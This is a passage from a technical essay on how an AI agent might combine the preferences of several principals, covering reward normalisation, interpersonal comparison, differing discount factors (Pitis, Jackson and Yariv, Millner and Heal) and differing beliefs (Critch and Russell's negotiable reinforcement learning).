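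Its main objection to scaling rewards by their range is that rare extremes can determine the weights. Suppose Alice cares only whether the agent keeps her files private, while Bob cares how well the agent does his work. Most decisions change Bob's reward by 1, but the best and worst possible policies differ by 1,000. If both rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Alice's privacy counts a thousand times as much as an ordinary decision does for Bob, so she wins nearly every conflict between them. A few extremes matter less when rewards are scaled by their variance, because the variance depends on all the options.

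One argument for equalizing variance starts from a principal who is indifferent between all options and so has no influence on how the sum ranks them. The further a principal's utilities are from such a flat list, the more influence she has. Ordinary geometric distance from a flat list is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. If we instead measure distance by the largest gap on any single option, the same argument leads back to equal ranges.

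Another argument is based on how much decisions would improve, by a principal's own standards, if she were given slightly more weight. Under certain assumptions, including ignorance about which preferences will come up, the expected improvement is the same for everyone if their rewards have equal variance. Counting only how often the extra weight changes the decision leads to a different rule, which equalises the average difference in reward between two options.

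Variance normalization does not solve the problem with D either. If each plan counts equally, the rule makes Bob's weight about 9.7 times Alice's when the plans are A, B and C, which is within the range of 3.75 to 35 where C wins. Adding the original D lowers the ratio to about 1.05, and A wins. Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting had the same problem when they added an action that both theories rated badly.

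Unlike the range, the variance also depends on how many times each option is listed. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes indifference to clones, meaning that duplicating an option changes nothing, among its tests for scaling methods. An agent with infinitely many policies needs a probability distribution over them to calculate a variance, which raises the problem of duplicated actions again.

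### Evidence from outside the choices

If choices do not reveal the ratios, noticeable differences in happiness might. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that utility can be compared between people, and draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. The smallest improvement that a person can notice would serve as a common unit. If Alice could notice 30 steps between two plans and Bob only three, the choice would matter ten times as much to her. Researchers could try to measure these steps. But the method gives more weight to people who notice finer differences, and it assumes that one noticeable step is worth the same to everyone, which is part of what the comparison was supposed to settle.

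Money is more practical, since one can ask how much each principal would pay. Peitler and Schlag show that the result can depend on which good serves as money. Suppose an apple is worth three coins to Alice, and a coin is worth two apples to Bob. The agent can give Alice one apple or Bob two coins. Alice's gain is larger when measured in coins (3 against 2), but Bob's is larger when measured in apples (4 against 1).

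They also work through a case where money and range scaling disagree. A monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus is the amount by which people's willingness to pay exceeds what they actually pay:

| | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total | $71,250 | $82,500 |
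| Students, scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults, scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The dollar total is higher under one price. If there are as many students as adults, the scaled total is higher under separate prices. Under one price, the adults could compensate the students and still be better off, which is the best argument for adding dollars. But such payments rarely happen, and an agent that acts for several principals will often have no way to arrange them.

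Another option is to ask people how much they care, but their answers depend partly on how one asks. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips from a driving game that had fixed scores for moves, coins and reaching the goal. Training people beforehand changed which clips they preferred, and in some settings rewording the question did too, even though the scores stayed the same. If wording can change which clip people prefer, their stated strength of preference is a rough measure at best.

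### Can anyone compare two people?

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation allows us to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, because we can look only into our own minds. He accepted that people make such comparisons but denied that economics could establish them as facts. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* finds that welfare economics still has no agreed way to make these comparisons, because a person's preferences between outcomes offer no apparent basis for them.

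Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks economists took this sort of scepticism too far. He blames Arrow's independence condition on the uncritical use of logical positivism, the view that a factual claim has meaning only if observation can test it. Applied strictly, that standard would also rule out much of what we believe about other people's pain.

Harsanyi held that we compare how well off people are all the time, by imagining ourselves in their position with their tastes as well as their circumstances. We can ask, for example, whether it would be better to be Alice under plan C or Bob under plan B. He thought that people who knew enough psychology would largely agree on the answers, since the same general laws explain how everyone's tastes develop. If they disagree, the agent has to combine their comparisons, which is the same kind of problem as combining the principals'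 preferences.

Sen took a position between the two, arguing that comparisons of people's welfare can be partial, with a range of plausible ratios between one person's units and another's instead of a single ratio. In his example, Nero played his fiddle while Rome burned, and we can be sure that the Romans lost more than Nero gained without being able to say how many units of happiness each had.

Designers often need only a range for the ratio between two principals' rewards. If they are confident that one unit of Bob's return is worth between 5 and 20 units of Alice's, they can choose C without knowing the exact ratio. But if they think it could be worth anywhere between 1 and 50, they can't decide from the sum alone.

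They might then try to average over their uncertainty, but the winner can depend on whose unit is fixed. Suppose the ratio is equally likely to be 1 or 49. With Alice's unit fixed at 1, Bob's average weight is 25, so C wins. With Bob's unit fixed at 1, Alice's weight is either 1 or 1/49, which averages about 0.51. Bob's weight is only about twice Alice's, so A wins.

### Whether rankings avoid the comparison

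Defenders of voting over policies can say they don't need a common scale, because their rules don't compare one person's gain with another's. But these rules give equal ranks equal weight, so they must make the same choice whether Bob stands to lose a window seat or his life, as long as he ranks the lotteries the same way.

Pearce's example, as Peitler and Schlag retell it, shows what can go wrong. A planner chooses between $x$ and $y$ for five children. Under $x$, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under $y$, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer $x$.

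With only these two options, majority voting and the Borda count choose $x$. The proportional veto core chooses it 80% of the time and max-quantile half the time. The 0-to-1 sum also chooses $x$, because it counts the loss of a toy and the loss of a life as 1 each. Only a sum on a common scale that gives the life its proper weight reliably chooses $y$.

Peitler and Schlag answer by adding context in the form of four further outcomes. In each, a different one of the other four children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. Each child's scale now includes that child's own death. Suppose the fifth child also gets 1,000 toys under $y$, and a toy is worth a thousandth of the difference between death and the best outcome. On the 0-to-1 scale, the other four children then each lose 0.001 under $y$, and the fifth gains 0.999.

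An ordinary Borda count still gets this badly wrong. With six options and shared points for ties, $y$ gets 5 points and each of the outcomes in which a child dies gets 14. Ranks by volume cover lotteries too. Nearly every lottery over the six outcomes gives each child a noticeable risk of death, so $y$ has a rank above 0.99 for all five, while $x$ has rank 0 for the fifth. Alamdari and colleagues' version of Borda and max-quantile both use these ranks, so they avoid the mistake in this case.

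It escapes this problem only if the agent could bring about the other four deaths, since the polytope contains only policies that the agent can follow. Without those policies, the fifth child's death would count as no worse than a lost toy. Designers can include conceivable but impossible outcomes, as one of Peitler and Schlag's rules does, but they must then decide which ones to include, and plan D showed how much can depend on that choice.

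Equal influence can still be the right aim. A voter does not get a second ballot for caring more, and if ten firms buy equal shares in an agent, none should get more of its time because its manager feels strongly. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes the claim that two scales match from the claim that it is fair to treat them as if they did. The second claim can justify giving the firms equal influence without assuming anything about how strongly their managers feel. But it is a poor justification when one principal faces serious harm and the others a small inconvenience. Then even a very rough comparison is better than none. For example, $y$ is the better choice as long as the fifth child's life is worth more than four toys.

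## Whether the principals discount the future alike

The right exchange rate between two principals' rewards may change from one year to the next. In the hotel example, a year's delay cuts the value of a reward by a third for Alice and by two thirds for Bob, so no single rate fits both this year's rewards and next year's. Pitis gives a small example of what happens when an agent ignores this.

### Putting off work forever

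Each day, someone chooses between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so tomorrow's play counts only half as much as today's. Work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. These are two aims of one person, but they could equally be the wishes of two principals. The agent calculates each plan's return under each aim and adds the two returns:

| Plan | Calculation | Sum |
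|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. On the second day the agent adds up the returns again, counting from that day. The numbers are the same as before, so it again decides to play today and start work tomorrow. It does this every day, so it always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

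Either aim on its own would lead to consistent choices, but an agent that recalculates their sum each day can abandon its own plan. On the first day, the agent values the second day's play at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second day's work at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to work. On the second day, it compares 0.5 with 0.3 and plays.

### The impossibility theorem

Pitis asks whether any other way of combining the aims would avoid this, and sets out four axioms:

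- Rationality: the preferences of each principal and of the aggregate satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent prefers "take action $a$, then follow plan P" to "take action $a$, then follow plan Q" exactly when it prefers P to Q after taking $a$. The same holds for each principal.
- Pareto indifference, the same premise as in Harsanyi's theorem.
- Two technical conditions: the method must work for any combination of preferences, including different discount factors, and every principal must be able to affect the result.

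If there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no aggregate satisfies all four axioms.

For the proof, suppose the agent is about to take a certain action and compares two ways of continuing afterwards. Let $D_i$ be how much better the first continuation is for principal $i$, measured from the next step. Measured from now, the difference is $\gamma_i D_i$, because the immediate reward is the same in both cases and cancels out. By Harsanyi's theorem the aggregate is a weighted sum, so for two principals its difference now is $w_1\gamma_1D_1 + w_2\gamma_2D_2$. But the aggregate is also dynamically consistent, which gives it a discount factor of its own, $\gamma$. Its difference now must therefore also equal $\gamma$ times its difference at the next step:

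$$w_1\gamma_1D_1 + w_2\gamma_2D_2 = \gamma\,(w_1D_1 + w_2D_2)$$

We can choose two continuations that the first principal values equally and the second does not. Such a pair exists because some mixture of a continuation the first principal likes more and one she likes less is as good for her as a third. Then $D_1 = 0$, and the equation reduces to $\gamma_2 = \gamma$. Swapping the principals' roles gives $\gamma_1 = \gamma$. All the discount factors must therefore be equal, which contradicts the condition that the method work for any combination of preferences.

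### Letting the weights change

The proof uses the same weights now and at the next step. Pitis traces this to the assumption that the aggregate's preferences do not depend on what has already happened, and shows that the axioms are compatible without it. After each step, the agent multiplies every principal's weight by that principal's discount factor:

$$w_i(t+1) = \gamma_i\, w_i(t)$$

In the example, both weights start at 1. On the second day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Play is then worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent works as planned. On the third day, play is worth 0.125 and work 0.243.

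To account for the past, the agent now has to remember one extra number per principal, that principal's current weight. Storing the whole history would be impractical, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Once the state includes the weights, the reward is Markovian again and the usual algorithms apply. Pitis also allows discount factors that depend on the state and the action. If they are constant, the agent can work out every weight from the number of steps so far, so it needs to store only that number.

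### The hotel owners

Bahmani and colleagues look for the policy that maximises the sum of the returns when each principal has their own discount factor. If the hotel waits $k$ years before expanding, their formula gives Alice a return of $9 + 2(2/3)^k$ million and Bob a return of $4.5 - 2.5(1/3)^k$ million:

| Years of waiting | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
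| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expands | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Under Pitis's changing weights, the best plan is to expand after two years, although neither owner would choose it. At any point, expanding now instead of a year later gains Alice about 0.67 million and costs Bob about 1.67 million, so it raises the weighted sum once Bob's weight is less than 0.4 times Alice's. The ratio of his weight to hers starts at 1 and halves every year, so it is still above 0.4 after one year, at 1/2, but below it after two, at 1/4.

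The choice of scale still matters. Because Alice discounts less, a steady income adds twice as much to her return as to Bob's. If the agent multiplied each return by $1-\gamma_i$, so that a steady income counted the same for both, Bob's initial weight would be twice Alice's, and the agent would wait three years.

Suppose instead that the agent adds the returns afresh every year with equal weights. Each year it finds that waiting two more years is best, so it never expands. Bob gets his favourite plan and Alice gets the worst one in the table. Recalculating therefore favours the impatient owner, while following the original plan favours the patient one in the long run.

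A policy that depends only on the current state cannot track whether two years have passed. It can only expand with a fixed probability each year. Bahmani and colleagues report a total of 13.67 million for a policy that waits with probability 1/4, but this must be an error, since that probability gives about 13.25 million, less than never expanding. Waiting with probability 3/4 gives 13.67 million, of which Alice gets 10 million and Bob 3.67 million. The best waiting probability, about 0.81, gives only 13.68 million, so a policy that can track time would earn the two owners over 0.4 million more in total.

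### Simple policies are harder to find

A memoryless policy avoids the need to keep a clock, but it may be slightly worse and makes the problem harder. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even with only two principals who receive identical rewards.

In Bahmani and colleagues' proof, the principals have discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4, and the agent can make an investment that gives each of them a reward of -1, then 1 at every later step. The alternative reverses the signs of these rewards. The patient principal prefers the investment and the impatient one prefers the alternative. Investing lowers the sum of their discounted rewards by about 0.003 if the choice comes after two steps, but raises it by about 0.006 if the choice comes after three, because the impatient principal's discounted loss shrinks faster than the patient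 one's gain. A memoryless agent that may reach the same state at either time must make the same choice both times. The proof connects such states so that finding the best memoryless policy would solve 3-SAT, an NP-hard logic problem.

With a clock, the agent can find the best policy in a few stages:

1. It finds all the policies that are best for the most patient principal. Among these it keeps the ones that are best for the next most patient principal, and so on. The result is its long-run policy.
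2. For every state and action, it calculates how much each principal would gain or lose if the agent departed from the long-run policy once. After $j$ steps, principal $i$'s gain or loss shrinks by a factor of $\gamma_i^j$.
3. It finds the step after which no departure can raise the total.
4. It works backwards from that step to the start to find the best early departures.

The resulting policy needs no randomness and depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far. In the hotel example, it is best to wait for the first two years and then follow the long-run policy, which is to expand.

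The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the discount factors are "reasonably spaced", meaning that no two are extremely close together without being equal. Otherwise, the more patient principal's rewards take many steps to outweigh the other's. Discount factors of 10/19 and 11/21 (about 0.526 and 0.524) require 762 steps of calculation, while 100/199 and 101/201 require 120,324. This mainly makes exact answers harder to compute, since with discount factors near one half, rewards after the first hundred steps hardly affect anyone's return. In the researchers' tests on random MDPs, the running time grew linearly with the number of states, up to 2,000, and polynomially with the number of principals, up to 101.

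The first stage of the algorithm in effect gives the principals lexicographic priority, from most to least patient. After ten years Bob's weight is 1/1,024 of Alice's, and after twenty it is less than a millionth. The agent still adds up both owners' returns, but eventually Bob's wishes affect its choice only when Alice is indifferent between the options.

### Why not average the discount factors?

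*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) shows that giving a group one discount factor, as a compromise between those of its members, can go against everyone's wishes. Suppose one principal cares only about the present, with a discount factor of 0, and another counts all periods equally, with a discount factor of 1. The agent can make a change that adds 1 unit now, removes 6 in the next period and adds 6 in the one after. The first principal gains 1, and so does the second, since 1 − 6 + 6 = 1. But if the agent uses the average discount factor of 1/2, it calculates 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects the change.

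Jackson and Yariv study principals who all experience the same stream of consumption but discount it differently. They prove that if the group respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent in their sense, it must use the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members have the same discount factor, the member whose factor the group uses is a dictator.

A weighted sum that gives positive weight to people with different discount factors therefore cannot be time consistent in this sense. Jackson and Yariv give the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. If the couple can have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, their discounted values add up to 20 for the first option and 19.5 for the second, so they take the 10. If both options come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they wait for the 15. The couple's preference for immediate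 rewards is called present bias, and neither partner has it individually. As the options move further into the future, the couple's choices become more like Patience's.

Voting does not avoid the difficulty. Add a third principal with a discount factor of 1/2 and a second possible change, which adds 2 units now, removes 6 in the next period and adds 3 in the one after. The three principals value the options as follows:

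| Discount factor | No change | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A majority prefers the first change to no change, another majority prefers the second change to the first, and a third majority prefers no change to the second. Jackson and Yariv prove that cycles like this exist whenever there are at least three principals, all have the same utility for each period's consumption, and no majority shares a discount factor. So the principal with the middle discount factor does not always decide the vote, unlike the median voter when opinions lie along a line. Different discount factors are therefore a problem for preference-based approaches too.

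### Is a changing sum inconsistent?

Pitis shows that a weighted sum can be dynamically consistent, while Jackson and Yariv conclude that it must be time inconsistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, had already removed the apparent contradiction by separating three properties:

- Time consistency: today's ranking of tomorrow's plans is the same as tomorrow's ranking of them.
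- Time invariance: the agent ranks possible futures in the same way whenever it considers them.
- Stationarity: at any one moment, delaying two options by the same amount does not change which of them the agent prefers.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv prove that a group whose members discount differently cannot have stationary preferences unless it has a dictator. They conclude that such a group is time inconsistent because their definition of consistency also includes time invariance. A group that gives up time invariance can still be time consistent. The hotel's agent does this when it waits two years and then expands, even though the old hotel is the same in the third year as in the first.

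Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum of discounted returns is time consistent exactly when each weight changes in proportion to $\gamma_i^t$, the rule that Pitis later derived for MDPs. They also prove that this is equivalent to keeping the weights constant and counting every return from the start. On this second description, the agent is carrying out a bargain in which Bob gets his way early and Alice gets hers later, and Bob does not become less important over time.

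Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which people chose payments for others with assigned discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by the researchers' definition. Millner and Heal reply that the subjects made only one-off choices between fixed streams and never had to decide later whether to keep to a plan. The experiments therefore show that people's choices for a group are not stationary, but they don't show that people would abandon their plans.

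### Should the agent keep to the original weights?

Millner and Heal defend the changing weights with a story about twins. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives each half. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returns when they are 70 sees that their preferences are the same as before but their savings are unequal, so she gives some of Bertha's money to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already had her share.

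The argument also applies to the hotel's owners if they agreed to the bargain at the start. Bob got two years without the cost of expansion, and recalculating in the third year would let him keep that benefit without doing what he agreed to in return.

But the same rule can look much harsher. Suppose an agent can serve either Alice or Bob each year, a year of service is worth 1 to whoever receives it, and Bob's initial weight is three times Alice's. The ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's is 3 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 0.75 in the third, so the agent serves Bob for two years and never again. At the start, Bob would consider this an excellent deal, because his discounted return is 1.33 out of a possible 1.5. Ten years later he will probably see it differently. If he understood and accepted the terms, he has a weak case for changing them. He has a much stronger case if the designers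 only inferred his discount factor from his behaviour, because they may have mistaken impulsive choices for agreement to the terms.

Another possibility is for the agent to recalculate the sum at every date, taking into account that it will do the same later. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) develops this kind of approach for problems about when to stop, such as the hotel example. The agent looks for an equilibrium, which is a rule it will have no reason to abandon at any date if it expects to follow the rule afterwards. This restores consistency, but the result can be poor. With equal weights at every date, expanding the hotel now has a total of 13 million, while every possible delay has a total of at least 13.5 million, so the only equilibrium is never to expand. In Pitis's example, today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options,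 so the only equilibrium is to play forever.

Another approach is to keep stationarity but allow the group a broader class of preferences. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) considers groups choosing between projects with uncertain completion dates. If the group must maximise expected discounted utility, it can respect unanimity and be stationary only if one member is a dictator. With the broader class of preferences, it can do both without a dictator. But an agent with such preferences does not maximise an expected discounted reward, so the standard methods for solving MDPs do not directly apply.

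### Principals who come later

The twins live through the whole period. Millner and Heal contrast them with a country that discovers oil and has to decide in each generation how much to extract. Citizens alive now will probably decide according to their own views about the future, and so will their successors. Time invariance is more plausible as a description of this process, though Millner and Heal do not claim that it is the right way to decide.

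Pitis's stronger objection to dynamic consistency over long periods is that if today's ranking of future plans must always match the later ranking, the first period's preferences determine every later ranking. John Ferejohn and Talbot Page described this first-period dictatorship in 1978. Giving every future generation a positive weight at the start does not help much. If utilities are bounded, the weights of infinitely many generations must have a finite total, so nearly all the weight goes to a limited number of early generations.

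Treating all times equally creates a different problem. In the work-and-play example, the best fixed policy under such a rule is to always work, with a value of 3.00. But playing on the first day raises the first decision-maker's value to 3.20 without lowering any later decision-maker's value, so the time-neutral policy is not Pareto optimal.

One of Pitis's compromises is to let the agent keep to a plan for $N$ steps and then reset the weights. The first decision-maker loses little from this because it discounts the future heavily. It already does better by playing once and working for 30 days than by always working, whatever happens afterwards. But each block of $N$ steps has its own dictator, and in the example the agent plays once every $N$ steps.

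Pitis prefers historical discounting, in which the influence of past preferences fades gradually. The agent keeps a factor $y_i$ for each principal and updates it at every step:

$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}\,y_i + (1-\eta)\,w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight that the current generation would choose, $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the aggregate, and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent carries out the first generation's plan forever if $\eta$ is 1, and every generation starts afresh if it is 0.

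To test this, Pitis supposes that preferences shift over the first ten steps towards occasional play. This new aim has a discount factor of 0.9 and gives a reward for playing only if the agent has not played in the previous nine steps. The last column shows how good each result is by the standards of the first step:

| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Value for the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
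| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1.00 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With $\eta$ at 0.98, the first generation loses less than 0.1% of its value, and later generations eventually get the occasional play they want. But they wait more than 50 steps for it, and designers would still have to decide how long a delay is fair.

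The aggregate's discount factor $\gamma$ also needs a justification. Under the original rule, $\gamma$ rescales all the weights equally, so it doesn't change what the agent does. It does affect the agent's behavior under historical discounting, because the agent adds the rescaled old weights to new ones. In the original work-and-play example with $\eta$ at 0.5, the agent plays forever if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but plays twice and then works if $\gamma$ is 0.5. Pitis leaves the choice of $\gamma$ as an open moral question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

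### Which sum survives

When principals discount differently, an agent can still add their returns, provided that it calculates each return with that principal's own discount factor. It can't add their rewards at each step with fixed weights and then discount the total by one common factor. For any common factor $\gamma$, the sum of the returns equals

$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_i w_i \left(\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}\right)^{t} R_i(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

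Pitis adds the extra factor $(\gamma_i/\gamma)^t$ to the state. It equals 1 at every step for every principal only if they all share the discount factor $\gamma$. Kulkarni and Neth leave it out when they discount a combined reward by a single discount factor, and they set aside how to choose that discount factor.

In the hotel example, the best plan is to expand after two years, but no single discount factor gives the agent a reason to choose it. With a factor above 4/7 the agent expands at once, with a factor below 4/7 it never expands, and at exactly 4/7 every plan ties. The average of the owners' discount factors is 1/2, so an agent that used it would never expand.

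Pitis raises the possibility of an objective discount factor that the agent could apply to everyone, regardless of their preferences. Adding rewards at each step would then work again, but the agent would be overruling at least one owner about how much their own future is worth. If it used Alice's factor, it would expand at once and leave Bob with 2 million, valued at his own discount factor, which is his lowest return in the table. If it used Bob's, it would never expand, and Alice would get her lowest return.

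## Whether the principals share beliefs

The hotel's owners disagree about how much next year matters, but they agree on what the hotel will earn. Principals can also disagree about facts. Two partners in a firm may both want profits but expect different products to sell. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities of each policy's outcomes.

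### A bet about a cake

Critch and Russell illustrate the problem with an agent that is about to receive a cake for Alice and Bob. The agent can give the whole cake to one of them or split it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks.

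If the agent always splits the cake, each gets 20. It could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own beliefs, and Bob expects 27 by his, so both prefer this bet to splitting.

An agent that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet, and no fixed weights give both Alice and Bob 27. The colour doesn't change what each of the three options is worth to Alice or to Bob, so the agent makes the same choice whether the cake is red or green. It always gives Bob everything if Alice has less than a third of the total weight, gives Alice everything if she has more than two thirds, and splits the cake in between. At exactly one third, splitting ties with giving everything to Bob. The agent could let the colour break the tie, but Alice would still never get more than half a cake.

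The weights fail because the agent applies them after seeing the colour. If it instead adds up Alice's and Bob's expected utilities before seeing the colour, using each person's own beliefs, the bet scores 54 and splitting scores 40. It then has to carry out the bet without recalculating after it sees the colour. An agent that does recalculate needs weights that change, as it does when the principals have unequal discount factors.

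### A coin toss between two worlds

Critch and Russell work out how the weights must change. Their trick is to replace the two principals with one imaginary problem. Before anything else happens, a hidden coin lands on Alice's side with probability $w_1$ and on Bob's side with probability $w_2$. If it lands on Alice's side, the world works as she believes and the goal is to maximise her utility. Otherwise the world works as Bob believes and his utility is the goal. The expected utility of a policy in this problem is

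$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_1$ is an expectation by Alice's beliefs and $\mathbb{E}_2$ by Bob's. The convexity argument for summing still applies, so a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises this expression for some positive weights. In other words, it is the best policy for a single decision-maker who doesn't know how the coin landed.

Such a decision-maker learns about the coin from what she observes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each side is proportional to its initial probability times the probability that this side gave to the observations. After observations $o$ and past actions $a$, the agent should therefore choose its next action to maximise

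$$w_1 P_1(o \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o, a] + w_2 P_2(o \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid o, a]$$

In Critch and Russell's theorem, the agent uses each principal's own beliefs to value outcomes for that principal, and multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the agent has observed.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the cake to Alice then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets it. If the cake is green, the ratio is 1 to 9 and Bob gets it.

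If the principals have the same beliefs, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are always equal. Multiplying the weights by them then does not affect the choice, so the agent can use Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

Small disagreements may not affect the choice either. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, a red cake would shift the weights to 3:2. The agent would still split the cake, because it gives Alice the whole cake only when her weight is more than twice Bob's. A later cake can also undo the shift. Suppose the first red cake has made the weights 9:1, and Alice and Bob make the same predictions about a second cake. Another red cake would make the weights 81:1, while a green one would make them equal, and the agent would split that cake.

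In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) remarks that the hidden coin is odd. It ties a fact about how the world works to a claim about whose wishes ought to count, which many philosophers would call a confusion. He treats the coin as a fiction that simplifies the mathematics, but suggests that such an agent might feel as if it were discovering moral truths by observation.

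### Negotiable reinforcement learning

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that works this way. It moves around a grid called FrozenLake, which has one goal for each principal. The first principal believes every move succeeds. The second believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 probability of failing and taking the agent to a different neighbouring square.

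The researchers combined the two principals' models with a hidden coin, as above, and solved the resulting problem with point-based value iteration, which plans for a sample of the beliefs the agent might hold, here 331 of them. They then ran the agent in both kinds of world.

In the world without slipping, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal. By the ninth frame, it had made eight successful moves in a row and turned towards the first principal's goal. The second principal had given each success a probability of 0.8, so eight successes multiplied that principal's weight by 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, while the first principal's weight stayed the same. In the slippery world, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent went to the second principal's goal.

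A principal who is certain of something can therefore permanently lose all influence after a single surprise, because a weight of zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by. The other principal, who allowed for both possibilities, lost influence gradually.

Desai and colleagues also asked how the losing principal would view the agent along the way, since someone who expects nothing more from a shared agent may stop cooperating. They ran 100 simulations from each point on the two paths, using the losing principal's model. In the world without slipping, the second principal's expectations would have stayed high until the agent turned at frame 9, then dropped sharply. In the slippery world, the first principal would have lost hope at the first slip.

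*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) demonstrates the theorem in two runs on a tiny grid, where the agent always knew its own position and was uncertain only about which principal's model was right. One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the agent plans with models it already has, so the experiment isn't really reinforcement learning.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

A neutral observer who thinks red and green equally likely would advise against the cake bet, because it gives Alice and Bob an expected 15 each, while splitting gives them 20 each. Whatever the colour, the bet gives one person 30 and the other nothing, so the total is 30 instead of 40 no matter what probabilities the observer uses. The bet beats splitting for Alice only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and for Bob only if it is below one third, so at least one of them must be wrong to expect a gain.

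*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects at least 0.85 − 5 × 0.15 = 0.1 from fighting and prefers to fight. If society must respect every unanimous preference, it has to approve of the duel.

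The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term spurious unanimity for cases like this, where people agree on what to do but for conflicting reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997 and published in 2015), he imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to sweep away their traditional way of life, which they would welcome. Others love their traditions and expect the bridge to make life a little more convenient without threatening those traditions. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge, but no reason to refuse either, since an observer who knows only these conflicting reasons cannot tell which group is right. Gilboa and his co-authors likewise don't claim that the duel should be forbidden, only that the gentlemen's agreement does not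 justify it.

The Pareto condition in Critch and Russell's theorem counts a policy as an improvement whenever each principal expects to gain, even if their expectations cannot all be right. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a stricter test, in which a unanimous preference counts only if there is some shared belief under which everyone would still have it. The cake bet fails this test. A trade in which Alice gives Bob the icing for his share of the sponge passes, because it depends only on what each of them likes.

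### One belief and one utility function

Harsanyi's two demands, consistent choice and respect for unanimity, conflict when the principals hold different beliefs.

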